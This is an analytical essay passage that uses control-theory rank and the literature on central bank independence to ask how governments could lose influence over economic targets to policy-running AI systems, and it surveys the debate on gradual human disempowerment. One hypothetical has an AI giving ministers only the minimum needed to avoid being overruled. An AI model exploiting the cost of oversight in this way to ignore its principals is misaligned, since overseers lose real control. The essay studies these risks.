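Many central banks already pursue targets that someone else chose. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) distinguished two kinds of independence that earlier discussions had often conflated. A central bank has goal independence if it can choose the final goals of monetary policy, and instrument independence if it can choose how to pursue them. New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence, because a contract with the government set its goals. A bank told to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither. The Federal Reserve had instrument independence and, because its mandate was vague, considerable goal independence.

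The same distinction sorts the possible roles of an AI in the running example:

| Role of the AI | What ministers choose | Ministers' rank |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser, with no independence | Surplus and interest rate | 2 |
| Instrument independence only | Surplus and set point | 2 |
| Goal and instrument independence | Surplus | 1 |

Debelle and Fischer found reasons to oppose goal independence in all the theories they reviewed. A central bank has to trade the length and depth of recessions against the variability of inflation, and they did not want a bank isolated from politics to make that choice alone. They also compared 17 industrialised countries and found that inflation tended to be lower where the law required the central bank to pursue monetary stability, and where the bank could set its own discount rate and did not have to finance the government. The estimates were imprecise and leave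 the same doubt about cause and effect as Nordhaus's comparison of countries. Debelle still held to the distinction between goal and instrument independence in a 2017 Reserve Bank of Australia speech, *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, although by then central bank independence had come under more scrutiny.

The Federal Reserve's case suggests how an AI could acquire goal independence without anyone deciding to grant it. An AI with a numerical target for demand does not choose its goal, but one instructed to "keep the economy healthy" has to choose a value of y₁* itself. Ministers then lose the instrument in the second column of their matrix, because the AI uses it to pursue that value.

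The comparison with central banks is weaker for incentives. Debelle and Fischer describe contracts that cut a central banker's pay in proportion to inflation. Such a penalty has no obvious counterpart for software, so people would have to rely on training and testing. In a comment printed with the paper, Robert Hall suggested that a government could treat its central bankers as technicians who maximise whatever objective it assigns them. He thought the theory gave no way to distinguish this from independence with the right incentives. An AI that reliably followed its set point would be such a technician.

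### An AI that cuts people off from a variable

The economy with two state variables shows how people can lose influence over one outcome while keeping full control of another. In it, the government's stimulus, u, affects inflation, x₁, only through demand, x₂, with a coefficient of 0.5. Let an AI operate a separate instrument that affects inflation, such as a sales tax, and let it use this instrument to cancel the effect of demand. It then adds −0.5x₂ to the first equation, which leaves:

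x₁(t+1) = 0.8x₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t) + u(t)

For the government, the columns of Kalman's matrix are now B = (0, 1) and AB = (0, 0.5). These are proportional, so the matrix's rank has fallen from two to one. A stimulus of +2 followed by −1, which used to raise inflation by one point, now raises demand for one period and has no effect on inflation. Any gap in inflation shrinks by a fifth each period, whatever the government does.

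The government can still bring demand to any level in a single period, so officials who watched only demand would see nothing wrong. If the AI cancelled nine-tenths of the effect instead of all of it, the rank would be two again, but raising inflation by one point would take a stimulus of 20 per cent of national income, followed by one of −10 per cent.

This loss of influence can happen without anyone planning it. The coefficient of 0.5 would also fall to zero if private firms set their prices with software that did not respond to demand.

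A set point changes the result completely. Say that the AI also moves inflation a fifth of the way towards a value, π*, that the government chooses each period:

x₁(t+1) = 0.8x₁(t) + 0.2π*(t)

The government's two choices now have immediate effects of (0, 1) and (0.2, 0), which are independent. The government can therefore reach any combination of inflation and demand in one period and maintain it, which it could not do with the stimulus alone. To raise inflation by one point, it sets π* at 5 for one period and at 1 from then on. If people choose π*, the AI's extra instrument gives them path controllability; otherwise, they lose control of inflation.

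### Taking the instrument back

Governments would probably keep the power to overrule an AI. If ministers can only switch it off and leave the interest rate where it stands, they recover the budget's direct effects of −1 and +0.3 but have only one instrument for two targets. To restore the matrix to a rank of two, they also need the power to set the rate themselves and staff who know how.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) says that an overseer must have causal power over the risk, know when and how to act, have the self-control to do it, and want to reduce the risk. Rank measures something close to causal power but none of the other three conditions.

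Either the ministers or the AI could have the wrong estimate of k. If the AI's estimate was right and ministers believed k was 0.8, as in the earlier example, overruling the AI would leave the external balance 0.6 short of the target the AI would have hit. If the AI's estimate was wrong, overruling it would help, but ministers would need an independent way to know that it was wrong.

AI systems could also make errors grow too fast for people to step in. Under the wrong assignment in Mundell's example, which multiplied the error by 4.33 each round, an error of 0.01 per cent of national income in the surplus becomes about 15 per cent after five rounds. With a yearly budget, that takes five years, and somebody will surely step in before then. Two programs that responded to each other's settings every day, without waiting for the economy to react, would reach the same error in five days, and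 a committee that meets once a month would be too late. Limiting how far either program could move its instrument in a day would give people more time to act, but it would also slow the response to a real crisis.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish correcting single outputs as they appear from the slower work of redesigning or retraining the system in response to aggregate results. With a fast policy AI, people may be able to do only the slower work well, which would include changing set points and limits. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

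An override can have an effect even if nobody uses it. Debelle and Fischer describe a model by the economist Susanne Lohmann in which a government can overrule its central bank but suffers a loss if it does. The government never overrules the bank, but the threat makes the bank respond more strongly to large shocks than it otherwise would.

The same reasoning applies to an AI whose score falls whenever ministers overrule it. Suppose the AI's own set point for demand is 0, the ministers want demand to rise by 2, and overruling the AI is as bad for them as a squared miss of 1. They will overrule it if it leaves demand below 1, so it raises demand to exactly 1. If they had wanted a rise of only 0.8, their squared miss would have been 0.64, and the AI could have ignored them. The threat of an override gives ministers some influence over large disagreements and none over small ones. If overruling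 the AI became as bad for them as a squared miss of 4, perhaps because nobody in the central bank remembered how to set the rate, the AI could ignore their wish for a rise of 2 as well.

People can also keep legal control of an instrument but stop using it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies a system that can only give advice, and argues that it becomes an actor as its user stops second-guessing it. If ministers set the interest rate by giving a weight of 0.9 to an AI's recommendation and 0.1 to their own judgement, a one-point change in their judgement moves the rate by 0.1 points. If the weight on the recommendation reaches 1, their judgement no longer affects the rate, though they still sign every decision. Their legal powers still have rank two, because they could ignore the advice.

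### More instruments, and finer ones

AI could also add columns to the matrix by adding instruments. In the earlier case of two unconnected regions, a national tax could not control unemployment in each region separately. A separate tax in each region would solve the problem, and AI could make it practical to run many such taxes. Preston favoured few instruments because more of them require more calculations, but this matters less with modern computers.

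Extra instruments would also reduce the damage from uncertainty. In Brainard's example, four instruments cut the average loss from 0.20 to 0.06, and twenty would cut it to about 0.01. These figures assume that the errors in the estimated effects are unrelated, but a single AI that estimated all twenty effects from the same data might well make related errors. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the loss with twenty instruments would be 0.12, and most of it would remain however many more the government added.

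Nor would extra instruments solve Tobin's problem if all of them worked only through total demand.

Ministers could not set a thousand taxes by hand, so they would choose a few targets and leave the taxes to the AI. With two targets, inflation and employment, and a thousand independent taxes, 998 settings would remain open after both targets were met, and the AI would need some criterion for choosing them. Unless ministers also set targets for how taxes were distributed, the government would have complete control of inflation and employment, but the AI would make the political decision of which households and firms paid.

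### Losing influence without a takeover

In the examples so far, people lose influence to an AI with a definite target. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence without such an AI in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. In their view, economies, states and cultures have served human interests reasonably well because they could not function without people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute, firms and governments will come under pressure to use fewer people, and competitors will displace those that refuse.

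A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. People might try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but companies that had grown rich from AI would also lobby it and shape public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be a permanent loss of human influence and possibly extinction, even if no AI sought power. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

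*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that before people compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects their human members' values less well, much important work could drift away from human values while people are still doing it.

In Tinbergen's terms, this is an argument about the size of the multipliers. Workers can influence a government by withholding their labour. If people produce 60 per cent of a country's output, a strike by a tenth of them reduces output by roughly 6 per cent. If people produce only 6 per cent, the same strike reduces output by roughly 0.6 per cent, and a government can wait for it to end. The rank of the workers' instruments stays the same until their effect reaches zero, so it would be a very late warning of a gradual loss of influence.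 The smallest singular value would be more useful because it shrinks as the effect does.

In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asked when humans had ever been in control. He expected ownership of AI to be fairly decentralised, and he saw no real argument that a critical mass of AI systems would collude against people. The point about collusion does not address the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, which needs no coordination. His question about control is harder to answer, because no single voter has ever had a noticeable effect on inflation. A fair comparison therefore has to start from the limited influence people now have through parties, unions, markets and courts.

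Tom Davidson replied at more length in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which he described as very rough notes. He accepted that people would stop earning wages, but argued that some would own the capital, so the income would still go to humans. He wrote that if AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax it at more than 50 per cent. He expected power to become concentrated among a few owners, executives and officials. He guessed that, if AI could be kept aligned with human intentions, the disempowerment of everyone was about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

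Ownership and taxation are instruments that work only while companies and tax offices carry out what owners and parliaments decide. Kulveit and colleagues expect this link to weaken, so Davidson's reply depends on the state remaining responsive to somebody. The state seems likely enough to remain responsive to the people at the top of it, but much less likely to remain so to those who own little and whose work nobody needs.

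Davidson also argued that handing decisions to AI need not be a loss. An aligned AI may get people more of what they want than they could get themselves, and refusing its help could be a grave mistake. In the set-point example, ministers who gave up the interest rate could still hit both targets. This supports Davidson's argument, but only for people whose set points the AI follows.

One remedy that Kulveit and his co-authors suggest, according to 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, is to give everyone an AI delegate that represents their interests. The earlier conflict over a single target gives reason to doubt that this would work. When moving the instruments cost nothing, the side with the slightly higher limit got exactly what it wanted. On those assumptions, a citizen's delegate that was nearly as capable as a company's could achieve nothing. Real disputes are usually less one-sided,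 because fighting is expensive and courts and elections limit what the stronger party can do.

Critics also doubt that people would let the process run. Davidson pointed out that a gradual danger leaves time to study it and respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the process, such as organised resistance and open conflict. He does not find this reassuring, since he thinks the conflict itself could be among the most serious disruptions. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they expect it to weaken as AI gives states more influence over what people believe. Nobody has measured the strength of either kind of feedback, and 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios is.

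### Which people, and with what goals

If the rank is below N when calculated with the AI's responses included, people cannot choose all their targets freely in that model. This result is more definite than most arguments about losing control to AI. The loss of choice can occur even when the AI does exactly what its designers intended, as in the case where the AI held demand steady and the budget stopped affecting demand.

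Full rank does not prove that ministers control the economy, because ministers who sign whatever an AI recommends can also have it. Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control: setting and resetting goals, a working loop of observation, decision and action, enough capacity to counter disturbances, and subsystems whose goals fit the overall ones. Rank concerns the third. It takes the targets as given, so it would be the same if an AI had shaped the population's wishes through years of persuasive media.

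A low rank does not have to be permanent, either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Ministers would not meet that definition if they left the interest rate to an AI under a law that parliament can repeal. The paper represents human influence as a number from 0 to 1, and acknowledges that this number does not show how influence is divided among people.

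The same gap appears in the matrix if u_H stands for the choices of people in general. Suppose the company that built the AI chooses the AI's set point for demand, and ministers choose the budget. With both choices counted in u_H, the matrix has rank two, and people together have full control of both targets. But if the company picks a set point of 0 and the ministers want demand to rise by 2, demand stays at 0 whatever budget they pass.
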